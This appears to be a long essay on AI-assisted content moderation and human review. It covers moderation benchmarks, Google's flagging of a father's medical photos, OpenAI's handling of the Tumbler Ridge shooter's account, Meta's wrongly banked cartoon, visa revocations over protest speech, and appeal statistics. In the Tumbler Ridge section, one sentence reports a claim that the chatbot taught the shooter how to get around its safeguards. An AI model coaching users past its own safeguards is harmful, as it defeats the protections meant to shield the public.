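Recent language models are much better at spotting harmful posts than many of the systems now in use. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested several on posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts harmful. Bluesky's own system made no false flags among these posts but found only 12% of the harmful ones. The best model, from Google's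 Gemini 3.5 family, found 67%, and 55% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.6 found 58%, but only 31% of its flags were correct.

The models improved when given detailed rules. With only the names and descriptions of the labels, they flagged far more posts than people did, and the full rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. But most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual images, gore or self-harm, where the picture is often enough to decide whether the label applies. Bluesky leaves the "threat" label to human moderators.

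Threats are also rare. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) reports that 243 of 30,000 posts from three sites were judged violent by most coders. The rate was 1.56% on Parler, which had little moderation, and 0.12% on Reddit. With the same error rates as the system in the fraud example, a classifier's flags would be correct about 59% of the time on Parler but only about 10% on Reddit. A platform can't assume that a classifier will be as precise on its site as it was on another.

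The evidence on unlawful content is thinner. Von Cossel asked six models from 2024 and 2025 whether German posts broke the main provision of section 130. When he asked for just a verdict, the models flagged nearly all the unlawful posts, but only 28% to 37% of their flags were correct. Adding definitions and legal guidance to the request raised precision to 49% at best. The models tended to confuse offensive posts with illegal ones. For instance, most of them flagged Holocaust denial, although a different part of section 130 covers it.

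Precision rose sharply when he had the models answer a separate question for each element and let ordinary software combine the answers. The best three models were correct in 80% to 86% of their flags and still found 82% to 89% of the unlawful posts, but one of the other three found only 14%. When the software requires every element to be met, one wrong answer is enough to miss an unlawful post. If a model judged each of the six Rabat factors correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would recognise a post that met all six only 53% of the time (0.9^6).

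These results call for caution because Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, and the reference answers came from two lay annotators, without a court hearing to establish intent or effect. On a smaller set labelled by a legal expert, the best precision fell to 62%, but that set had only nine unlawful posts. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which deals with criminal insult and defamation, also says that current systems only partly meet the specific thresholds in each country's law.

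### Disagreement between models and between people

The choice of model can decide the outcome. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same artificial sentences about 125 groups. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 on Mistral's. Companies scale their scores differently, so part of this gap would disappear if each platform chose its threshold carefully. Some systems also rated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while others gave more weight to the overall sentiment, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. The study used models from 2024, but newer work is consistent with it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that moderation models' ratings matched people's judgments poorly for slurs that a group had reclaimed, where the meaning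 depends on who is speaking and why.

Instructions about political viewpoint can also change how a model labels an item. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models different political personas and found that the labels were not unanimous for 84% to 96% of the items in one dataset. That figure exaggerates the instability, since a single dissenting persona was enough for an item to count.

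People disagree too, even with guidance. Von Cossel's two lay annotators disagreed about whether 132 of the 1,000 German posts were punishable. In the study of 30,000 posts, coders struggled to tell when heated language became an actual threat of force, and the researchers settled such cases by majority vote.

A majority vote produces a single label but hides disagreement. Suppose ten lawyers read 100 borderline posts and split six to four on each. A model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, although four of the ten lawyers would disagree with each answer. An organisation that tests a model on legal categories should therefore keep the individual votes and report the model's accuracy separately for posts where people agreed and posts where they split. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of the field, cites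 a similar call to assess easy and hard cases separately.

Breaking the question into elements helps people as well as software. Zufall et al. (2022), who created the German dataset, found in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* that even laypeople could label posts consistently when the task was split into a series of simpler decisions. If two reviewers disagree, their manager can at least see whether they differ about the target, the intent or the likely effect.

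### What the models do well

There is still a good case for using language models, because the alternative is often no review at all. Majumdar and colleagues also judged about 35% of 1,000 posts harmful that Bluesky hadn't labelled but which closely resembled ones it had. The models identified 84% to 88% of the harmful posts. One open model that an organisation can run itself processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that rate, it would take under an hour and a half to review the study's 4,000 posts, while a person spending one minute on each would need about 67 hours. The commercial models cost roughly a cent per post or less.

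Cheaper models may be good enough for sorting. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), the best of 14 leading models ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 90% of the time, and a system that cost 20 to 300 times less did so 83% of the time. The test had only 56 comments, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger.

Models are also fairly consistent. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of the policy the models received, 95% to 96% of their answers stayed the same. A moderator who has read violent posts all day may well judge the last one differently from the first, and few people could keep all 26,298 words of Meta's policy in mind. Consistency helps users learn what a rule means in practice. But a consistent mistake affects everyone who writes the same kind of post, and hiring more reviewers won't correct it if they all defer to the same score.

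In a sensible arrangement, a model would find the posts, match each phrase to the legal element it might satisfy, and list what is missing. The reviewer would then open the thread, check the history, and decide on intent and likely effect herself.

### The father and the photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. A doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Google, whose process includes a check by a human moderator, closed the account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and phone number. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

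Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. The police searched his data, concluded there had been no crime, and told him about the investigation in December 2021. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused. It told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, and that they had later found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it must have been an innocent family moment.

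American law doesn't treat every picture of a naked child as abuse. For a picture like Mark's, the test is roughly whether it displays the child in a sexual way, and its purpose and setting can matter a great deal. The nurse's request was the best evidence of the purpose, but it wasn't in the photograph. A reviewer looking for redness was trying to infer the purpose from the image when the clinic could have confirmed it.

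Google's first report is fairly easy to defend. It had strong reasons to act quickly, because a real abuser could have gone on hurting a child, and American companies must report apparent abuse material when they find it. The refusal after the police had cleared him is much harder to justify, since by then Google had better evidence than its reviewers could ever get from the pictures.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

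In June 2025 OpenAI identified the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so. The company's leaders decided not to contact the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

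On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Police identified 18-year-old Van Rootselaar as the suspect and found her dead at the scene.

OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had found no credible or imminent planning. The messages probably weren't true threats either, because she wrote them to a chatbot rather than to anyone who might have feared her. A reviewer could therefore have applied both tests correctly without answering the most important question, whether she was dangerous.

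Police had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health, and guns had at one point been temporarily removed from it. That history could have helped, and a referral would have combined it with the chats that OpenAI's reviewers had. It might not have prevented the attack, though, since the police already knew about her.

Knowing what happened makes the decision look worse than it may have looked in June. Judging it fairly requires knowing how many other accounts contained similar messages. If 5,000 did and only one of those users went on to attack someone, reporting them all would have sent the police to 4,999 people who hurt nobody.

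The dispute is now partly about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that employees recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company in California, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Later that week the Canadian government said new reporting on the chats raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). An American journalist had reported that the chatbot taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

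According to the lawsuits, some reviewers recognised the danger but had no authority to act on it. If OpenAI is right, the standard deserves more attention than the people who applied it. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so even a perfect reading of the messages in June might not have shown that violence was imminent. A company could drop the imminence requirement and refer anyone who seemed credibly dangerous, but it would then report many more harmless people to the police, including some with explanations as good as Mark's.

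## Political speech flagged by platforms and governments

A cartoon of police officers beating a man could be praise for the police or a protest against them, and a reviewer who knows the country can usually tell which. But if a government wants to punish the protest, reading the cartoon correctly won't help the person who posted it. A reviewer of political speech therefore has to ask both what the speech means and whether the organisation is allowed to act on it.

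### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a parody of the national police crest as a comment. It showed three officers with raised batons beating and kicking someone on the ground. It carried the words "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick), a play on the force's motto, "Dios y Patria" (God and country).

Facebook removed the comment 16 months after it was posted, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The comment had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it. Facebook's owner, Meta, set up the Board to hear appeals, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

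A Meta reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a "Media Matching Service bank" for criminal organisations. Reviewers can add an image to such a bank when they decide that it breaks a rule. Meta turns the image into a string of data called a hash, and its software compares other posts with the hash to find copies. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American campaign group, understood the bank to contain only content that Meta had already found to break the rules, so it would not detect new examples.

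The software matched the comment correctly, because the image was the same. A reviewer who checked only the match would have approved the removal. To find the error, someone had to look at the cartoon again and ask why it was in the bank.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* confirms that the company first removed a comment with a cartoon condemning police violence under its policy on dangerous organisations, then kept it down on appeal under its policy on violence and incitement. The second policy is aimed at threats and real risks of physical harm, but the cartoon threatened nobody. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

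If a reviewer gives a new reason for removing a post when the user appeals, that is a warning sign that she may be looking for a way to keep the original result. If the original reason was wrong, she should normally restore the post. If she thinks the post breaks another rule, the user should have a chance to respond before she decides.

### How one mistake spread

Meta also removed the same cartoon when other users posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (about 98%) succeeded. The other five appeals, presumably including this user's, failed although the picture was identical. Meta told the Oversight Board how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of the system. If 5% of the affected users appealed, Meta would have made about 4,300 removals.

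Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, so Meta's reviewers corrected the same mistake 210 times without removing its cause. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's comment, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board chose the case.

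To avoid adding the wrong image, Meta also required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to a bank under this policy. This safeguard is weaker if neither reviewer recognises the joke.

A company could catch such a mistake after a few appeals. Suppose an image does break the rules, and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of the appeals about it. The chance that the first three appeals all succeed is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three do succeed, the company has good reason to suspend automatic removal and have someone re-examine the image. The real chance would be higher if reviewers tended to make the same mistake, but a false alarm would lead to only one more review.

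The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images whose removals are often appealed and usually overturned. It also asked Meta to set a time limit for removing a wrongly banked image from its bank after an alert, and to publish error rates for each content policy. Meta usually audited individual banks and couldn't readily tell how accurate matching was across a whole policy, although it said it was developing a single measure. Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

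### Meta's changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced a broader retreat from automated removal in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta would concentrate its automated systems on illegal content and serious violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, it would wait for someone to report a post. In more cases, it would require several reviewers to agree before removing something. It had also begun using large language models as a second check on some posts.

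If platforms waited for user reports before acting, they would leave up a comment that three people had seen and nobody had complained about. But Meta removed the Colombian cartoon under its policy on dangerous organisations, which also covers terrorist groups, so automated matching would probably continue under that policy. That is understandable, since waiting for a complaint about a recruitment video could do real harm, but it leaves political satire at risk when it shows violence or imitates an official emblem. The cartoon had already been through a two-reviewer check, so requiring more reviewers is no substitute for choosing people who understand the subject.

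Opponents of a political post can organise to report it. A reviewer should treat 500 reports from such a campaign as one reason to look at the post, because their number is weak evidence that it breaks a rule.

### How students' names reached the State Department

In January 2025, President Trump issued two executive orders, one directing officials to ensure that foreigners in the country did not support terrorists and the other on antisemitism. By March, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was investigating foreign students and academics who had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. DHS also terminated thousands of student records that spring.

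That month Axios reported, citing senior State Department officials, that the department would use AI to search student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas. Since June 2025 the department has openly required student visa applicants to make their profiles public for vetting, but that doesn't show whether a person or software reads them first.

The best evidence about the protesters comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a case that the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and others brought in Massachusetts. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days and ruled in September 2025. His findings are also part of the agreed record in a later California case, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026). That decision's findings of fact describe analysts working from lists of names and don't mention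 AI. They don't rule out AI screening elsewhere, since they cover only a small group of cases in detail.

DHS leaders gave over 5,000 names of people involved in protests, including American citizens, to the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. At least 75% of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The office borrowed analysts from units such as counterterrorism and cyber intelligence to work through the list.

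| Stage | What officials examined | Cases that went forward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial list | Names from Canary Mission and other sources | Over 5,000 |
| HSI analysts | Criminal and immigration records, online posts, news articles | About 100 to 200 reports |
| HSI's National Security Division | Whether a report justified a referral | About 10 to 50 referrals to the State Department |
| State Department staff | The referral letter and the report | A recommendation to a senior official |
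| Final decision | The recommendation | A visa revocation, or a deportation finding by the Secretary of State himself |

The human review was thorough by the measures that organisations often use. Analysts took no further action on about 95% of the names. About 25% to 30% of referrals involving temporary visa holders, such as students, ended without a revocation or a deportation finding because the State Department wanted more information or thought the evidence too weak.

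Judge Young nevertheless called the process "essentially frictionless". He saw virtually no evidence that anyone had seriously questioned whether purely political speech could count as support for terrorism. He also found that officials almost always approved the names that investigators referred to them. Reviewers who reject a high share of cases may still be choosing the rest on an unlawful basis.

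### A question that nobody answered

Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office, told his analysts to look for support for Hamas or other terrorist organisations, but he received no definition of "support". He testified that analysts looked for indicators, such as donations or statements praising a terrorist leader, and didn't judge whether the activity supported terrorism.

The officials above them didn't settle what counted as antisemitism either. John Armstrong, the State Department's senior consular official, had received no guidance on it and relied on what he called a common understanding. The department's web page said that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of other countries could not be regarded as antisemitic. Yet Armstrong testified that calling for an arms embargo on Israel, or for limits on military aid, could contribute to a revocation.

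The papers on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, show officials repeating an accusation with increasing certainty. HSI's report of 10 March cited "open-source reporting" for the claim that he spread Hamas propaganda, and noted that he appeared to post pro-Palestinian content. Four days later, a referral letter described him as "actively supporting Hamas terrorism". Armstrong quoted those words the next day, although his staff had found no further public evidence of antisemitic conduct. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then declared Khan Suri deportable, writing that he deferred to the DHS assessment. None of the three levels of review added independent evidence that Khan Suri supported terrorism.

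Careful review could have corrected some errors in these files. Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate student and permanent resident, had attended a protest "where Hamas fliers were distributed", according to the referral letter. Four days after the letter, the White House press secretary told reporters that Khalil had distributed such fliers himself. A reviewer could have asked who handed them out and looked for a witness or a video. There was little time for this, because agents arrested Khalil on the evening of 8 March 2025, two days after HSI issued its report.

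The government denies that it had a policy of punishing opinions. Armstrong testified that nobody had told him to revoke visas over protected speech. Andre Watson, who signed the referral letters and had also defended the student-record terminations in court, said he knew of no decision to remove anyone for political speech. Officials had a legitimate reason to protect Jewish students from threats and harassment, but they needed evidence of what each person had done, and an article criticising Israel isn't evidence of harassment.

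### Rümeysa Öztürk's article

In March 2024 Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, co-wrote an article in the student newspaper. It criticised the university for rejecting student resolutions that urged it to recognise a genocide in Gaza and divest from Israeli companies. Canary Mission published a profile of her in February 2025, and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) produced its report on 17 March.

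The report attached the article and noted that she had no criminal history. It also linked her to a student group that Tufts had suspended, partly over signs showing weapons. Analysts couldn't find images matching the description of the signs.

Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, wrote that DHS had provided no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. He added that DHS had not linked her to the conduct that led to the group's suspension.

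In most of the cases in earlier sections, a reviewer who wrote this would have cleared the person. Wilson recommended revoking her visa anyway, because the law gave the department discretion to do so. Armstrong approved the recommendation the same day. He later testified that the "key things" were her protest against Tufts' relationship with Israel and her activities and associations in co-writing the article.

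Officers arrested Öztürk outside her home four days later and took her to an immigration jail in Louisiana. She spent about six weeks in detention before a federal court ordered her release. A DHS spokesperson claimed the article glorified and supported terrorists, although Wilson's memo had found no evidence of any such statement. The government continued trying to deport her until she decided to leave the country in April 2026.

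More time, better training or a fuller file would hardly have changed the outcome. Wilson had already identified what evidence was missing, but the department didn't need that evidence to revoke her visa.

### *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*

On 28 August 2026 Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government could not use its immigration powers in this way. The plaintiffs were Stanford University's student newspaper and a foreign former student at another university, identified as Jane Doe (Associated Press, 2026). The case concerned two powers of the Secretary of State.

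A US immigration law lets the Secretary of State have a noncitizen deported if the person's presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. Congress generally barred the Secretary from using this power because of a person's lawful beliefs, statements or associations, but allowed an exception if the Secretary "personally determines" that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. The government could identify only four uses of the power before 2025, and none of them involved speech in the United States.

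The other power lets the Secretary or a consular officer revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion". Armstrong agreed in court that this meant for any reason. Under the statute, a judge can review a revocation only during deportation proceedings in which it is the sole ground for removal, so a student who is abroad when the department cancels her visa has no such hearing. When reporters asked about Öztürk, Rubio said that judges don't issue student visas and nobody has a right to one.

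The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that both powers are unconstitutional when the government uses them against protected speech. The First Amendment protects foreigners living in the country as well as citizens, and the government conceded that the exception in the deportation law depends on the content and viewpoint of what someone says. The government therefore had to show that the exception was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. It failed to do so because officials could already remove people for terrorism, espionage or dangerous crimes without relying on their opinions.

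The judge also found the deportation exception too vague. Students would have to guess what American foreign policy was on a given day and what the Secretary might consider harmful to it. At trial, the government's lawyer suggested that commenting on a peace deal under negotiation abroad might be enough to trigger the exception. The exception also covers "expected" beliefs, so the Secretary could deport someone for an opinion he predicts she will hold. The judge warned that such a prediction could rest on stereotypes or what the person reads. A model that estimated students' future views from their posts would have the same defect, however accurate it was.

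The ruling covers only protected speech, so it doesn't shield someone who makes true threats, incites violence or works for a terrorist organisation. The government can still use the foreign policy ground if its case doesn't rely on protected speech. The judge didn't decide whether officials may refuse to admit people because of their opinions. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a district court. In his memo on Khan Suri, Armstrong had warned that courts would probably look closely at a decision based on an academic's public statements.

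### Wrong findings and unlawful criteria

The Colombian user and Öztürk both suffered for criticising people in power, but ordinary review could fix only the Colombian user's case. Meta's rules allowed the cartoon, which a reviewer had misunderstood, so a better reviewer could restore it and take it out of the bank. Officials revoked Öztürk's visa because of the opinion in her article, which the reviewer in her case had understood well enough.

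Human review can correct a wrong finding about what someone said, did or meant, but a punishment imposed for an unlawful reason remains unlawful even if the finding is correct. More accurate review could even make a policy of punishing critics more effective, because officials would identify more critics and mistake fewer other people for them.

The deportation law shows this especially clearly because its main safeguard was human review at the highest level. The Secretary of State had to decide each case personally, and he clearly had the authority to do so. Judge Wise pointed out that Congress had limited who could make the decision but not which speech could justify it.

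The distinction is less clear for a private platform. The First Amendment restrains the government, not Meta, so Meta could generally ban cartoons of the police. If it did, its reviewers would be right to remove this one under the company's rules. The Oversight Board could still object, because Meta has committed itself to international human rights standards, which strongly protect political speech.

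A case can involve both a factual error and an unlawful reason for acting. If Khalil handed out no fliers, a reviewer could correct the claim that he did, but deporting him for his protected speech at the protest would still be unlawful. Reviewers who correct a small factual error may feel they have done their job, and their signatures can make the decision look fairer than it is.

### Instructions for political cases

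A lawyer should approve the criterion before anyone searches for names or posts. "Supports terrorism" isn't precise enough, because American law protects independent advocacy, even for a terrorist group, but doesn't protect giving the group money or services. Reviewers' instructions should specify which acts count and give examples of acts that don't.

A reviewer should also send a case to a lawyer whenever the proposed reason for acting is an opinion, a peaceful protest or membership of a lawful group. The lawyer must be able to stop the action while considering the case, because a warning that nobody has to answer is a weak safeguard. In a memo on Khalil, Armstrong warned that courts might examine the basis for the decision, but Rubio approved the recommendation the same day. Lawyers who doubted Robodebt also found that their warnings could go unanswered.

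At least one reviewer should know the language and the local politics. A reviewer of the Colombian cartoon needed to recognise a joke about the police motto and know that people were protesting over a killing. If no such reviewer is available, the organisation should leave the post up unless there are signs of urgent danger. When the concern is incitement, the reviewer should use the Rabat factors to judge the post's context and likely effect.

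The reviewer needs the full post, the thread and the original source of every accusation. Without them, she might count a repeated claim as new evidence, as could easily have happened with Khan Suri's papers. She should note who first made each claim and quote the exact words that break the rule. If she can't find any, she should clear the case.

The reviewer should also test whether she would apply the same rule to the opposite view. Suppose a student urges her university to divest from Russian companies and accuses Russia of genocide in Ukraine. If the reviewer would ignore that article but flag Öztürk's, she is probably reacting to the opinion. Everything else in the comparison has to be the same, including any threats and the speaker's influence. An organisation could test this by giving reviewers matched pairs of posts in random order and comparing how often they flag each side.

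Treating both sides alike isn't enough for a government. A rule that deported foreign students for writing any article about the Middle East would meet that standard but still punish them for protected speech.

Finally, platforms should not automatically apply a single decision about political speech to other posts. When a post matches a banked image, the platform could leave it up and send it to a reviewer. Even if the Colombian cartoon had matched 4,300 posts, the reviewer would probably have found the mistake within the first 20, which would take 20 minutes at a minute each. Automatic removal is easier to defend for images that are illegal in almost any context, such as child sexual abuse material. A news organisation or a critic may have good reason to republish a militant group's poster, so the bank also needs a way to record permitted uses.

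### The articles that nobody wrote

Some people in the Stanford case were harmed even though no official had opened their files. Jane Doe had used pro-Palestinian slogans online and had a Canary Mission profile, but as far as she knew the government had taken no action against her. After reading about the arrests of Khalil and Öztürk, she stopped attending protests and deleted a social media account. The only public sign of support she still allowed herself was wearing watermelon earrings, which have the colours of the Palestinian flag and are easy to take off.

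At *The Stanford Daily*, one foreign student quit as an editor, and another asked the newspaper to take down all her articles. A third decided not to publish a report on a vigil where Jewish and Palestinian families together honoured people who had died in Gaza. International students largely stopped speaking to the paper's journalists, which also deprived American readers of their views.

HSI had sent the State Department at most about 50 referrals from the protest list, but a few well-publicised arrests were enough to frighten many others. Perfect review of those referrals would have spared the people named in them, but it would have done much less for students who stayed silent because they couldn't tell which opinions were safe.

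The government argued that the plaintiffs faced little risk because it had recently taken far fewer such actions. Judge Wise replied that college campuses had fallen silent, so officials had little left to act against. A manager who watches only the number of flags could make the same mistake, because flags for political posts may fall when reviewers become more careful or when people stop posting. The organisation should check how much people are still saying about the subject, and ask users or student newspapers whether they have withdrawn anything out of fear.

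To reassure people who have gone quiet, an organisation has to say publicly which speech it won't punish and then keep to that. The newspaper's members knew of no official who had disavowed using these powers against protected speech, except in the government's court filings.

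## Appeals and tests that show whether review works

Appeals are the easiest way for an organisation to find its reviewers' mistakes, because the people affected do most of the searching. But people can appeal only if they know about a decision and understand it well enough to dispute it. The organisation has to test its reviewers to find the mistakes that nobody reports.

### What to tell the person affected

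A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, had rated her a poor risk by automated means. She wanted to know how, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

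The explanation has to concern her own case, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough (Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant, "We would have lent you £8,000 but not £12,000", which the applicant can act on.

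A firm that wants to withhold part of an explanation to protect a trade secret or another person's data has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see.

In April 2026 the Dutch regulator published draft guidelines on writing these explanations. An organisation should give everyone a general account of the process, usually before the decision. Anyone who asks should also get an account of their own case, including the data that affected the decision, the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Explanations should start with the most important points and offer further detail to those who want it. The regulator also advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court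 had found unclear.

The draft gives an example of a bad letter, in which a lender tells an applicant that he "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", and a better one, which tells him that the amount he asked for had the most effect (PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026)). The regulator doesn't accept a language model's account of its own reasoning as an explanation, and it expects organisations to work out whether they can explain a system before using it. It planned to publish the final guidelines later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a conference notice.

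A good explanation can reveal a problem that a reviewer would miss. The draft describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A reviewer could have checked his income and debts, found them correct and confirmed the refusal.

Comparisons like this are much less useful when the data are wrong. Suppose the welfare agency had stopped Sarah Khan's benefit because of the other woman's wages. "You would have kept your benefit if you had earned less than £400 a month" might be accurate, but it would only confuse her, because she had earned nothing. She needs to know that the wages came from a warehouse in Leeds so that she can tell the agency it has the wrong person. The agency can tell her this without revealing the other woman's address or National Insurance number.

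The notice should also explain how to appeal and whether payments will continue during the appeal. In a Dutch survey of 1,480 people, nearly two in five didn't know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

The Dutch draft covers only fully automated decisions, but people need an explanation just as much when a human has reviewed their case. That explanation should also be easier to write, because a careful reviewer will already have recorded the fact that decided the case.

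### Why a fresh reviewer should decide

An appeal is worth little if the same software decides it again. If software mistakenly removed a cartoon because it matched an image in a database of prohibited content, running the match again would repeat the mistake. Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and doesn't let them make those decisions solely by automated means. The word "supervise" leaves some doubt about how closely a person must read each complaint, and the article doesn't require that person to be new to the case.

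Someone new should hear the appeal. The original reviewer has a reputation to protect and has already made up her mind. A colleague who starts from the first decision can have much the same problem, as the FBI examiners did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. Cigna's refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test stood until an outside reviewer overturned it.

The person who decides an appeal should have had no part in the first decision and shouldn't report to whoever made it. She will know that the first decision went against the appellant, but she should still write down her own view before she sees the score or the first reviewer's reasons. She should then read those reasons before she decides, in case the first reviewer noticed something she missed.

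### What Medicare appeals can show

Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private part of Medicare, often require patients to get approval before they receive care. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and wholly or partly refused 4.1 million, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

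The 80.7% reversal rate covers only the 11.5% of insurers' refusals that were appealed, so it doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. About 9.3% of all refusals were reversed (0.115 × 0.807), or roughly 380,000. Another 91,000 or so were upheld on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million.

The table shows two ways in which 1,000 refusals could produce almost exactly these figures. It assumes that every appeal reaches the right result.

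| | If nearly everyone with a good case appeals | If people appeal almost at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong refusals appealed and reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Correct refusals appealed and upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 10% | 80% |

The true error rate is probably somewhere in between. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which suggests that unchallenged refusals were wrong less often than those that were appealed. But some of the sickest patients will have had good cases and been too weak to appeal.

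A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked required documents. In that case, the reviewer could have followed the rules in refusing it, although the patient still had to wait for care. The figures also cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

Comparisons of appeal rates give mixed evidence. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. That is what one would expect if people who seldom appeal choose their strongest cases. But among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%). This is weak evidence against that explanation because Kaiser is unusual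 in generally running its own hospitals.

An insurer could estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong by giving a random sample of them to fresh reviewers, who would ask for any missing documents. If 60 out of 300 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 25%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such samples. Outsiders can't do this with the data that insurers report to the government, which contain only totals.

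The same caution applies to the "90% error rate" in the nH Predict lawsuit.

### Errors planted in the queue

An organisation can measure how often reviewers notice wrong outputs by putting some in the queue on purpose. It takes closed cases where the right answer is firmly established, attaches a wrong flag or score to each, and mixes them with the live work. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. Somebody has to remove the test files before any decision takes effect, so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test.

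The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes. Nearly everyone would catch a birth year of 1890, but far fewer would catch a swapped day and month like the one in Sarah Khan's file. The test also needs files with correct outputs, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overriding everything.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but the sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. The agency in the fraud example flags 9,990 honest people a month. If its reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, they fail to clear between about 2,800 and 5,400 of those people each month.

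With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%, so four times as many files would only halve its width. If reviewers caught 36 of 50 errors in the following month's test, up from 30, the rise could easily be due to chance.

This kind of test works better for evaluating a team than one reviewer. If 33 reviewers share 50 planted files, each will see only one or two. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and sees two planted files would miss both 16% of the time, so a manager shouldn't discipline her for it.

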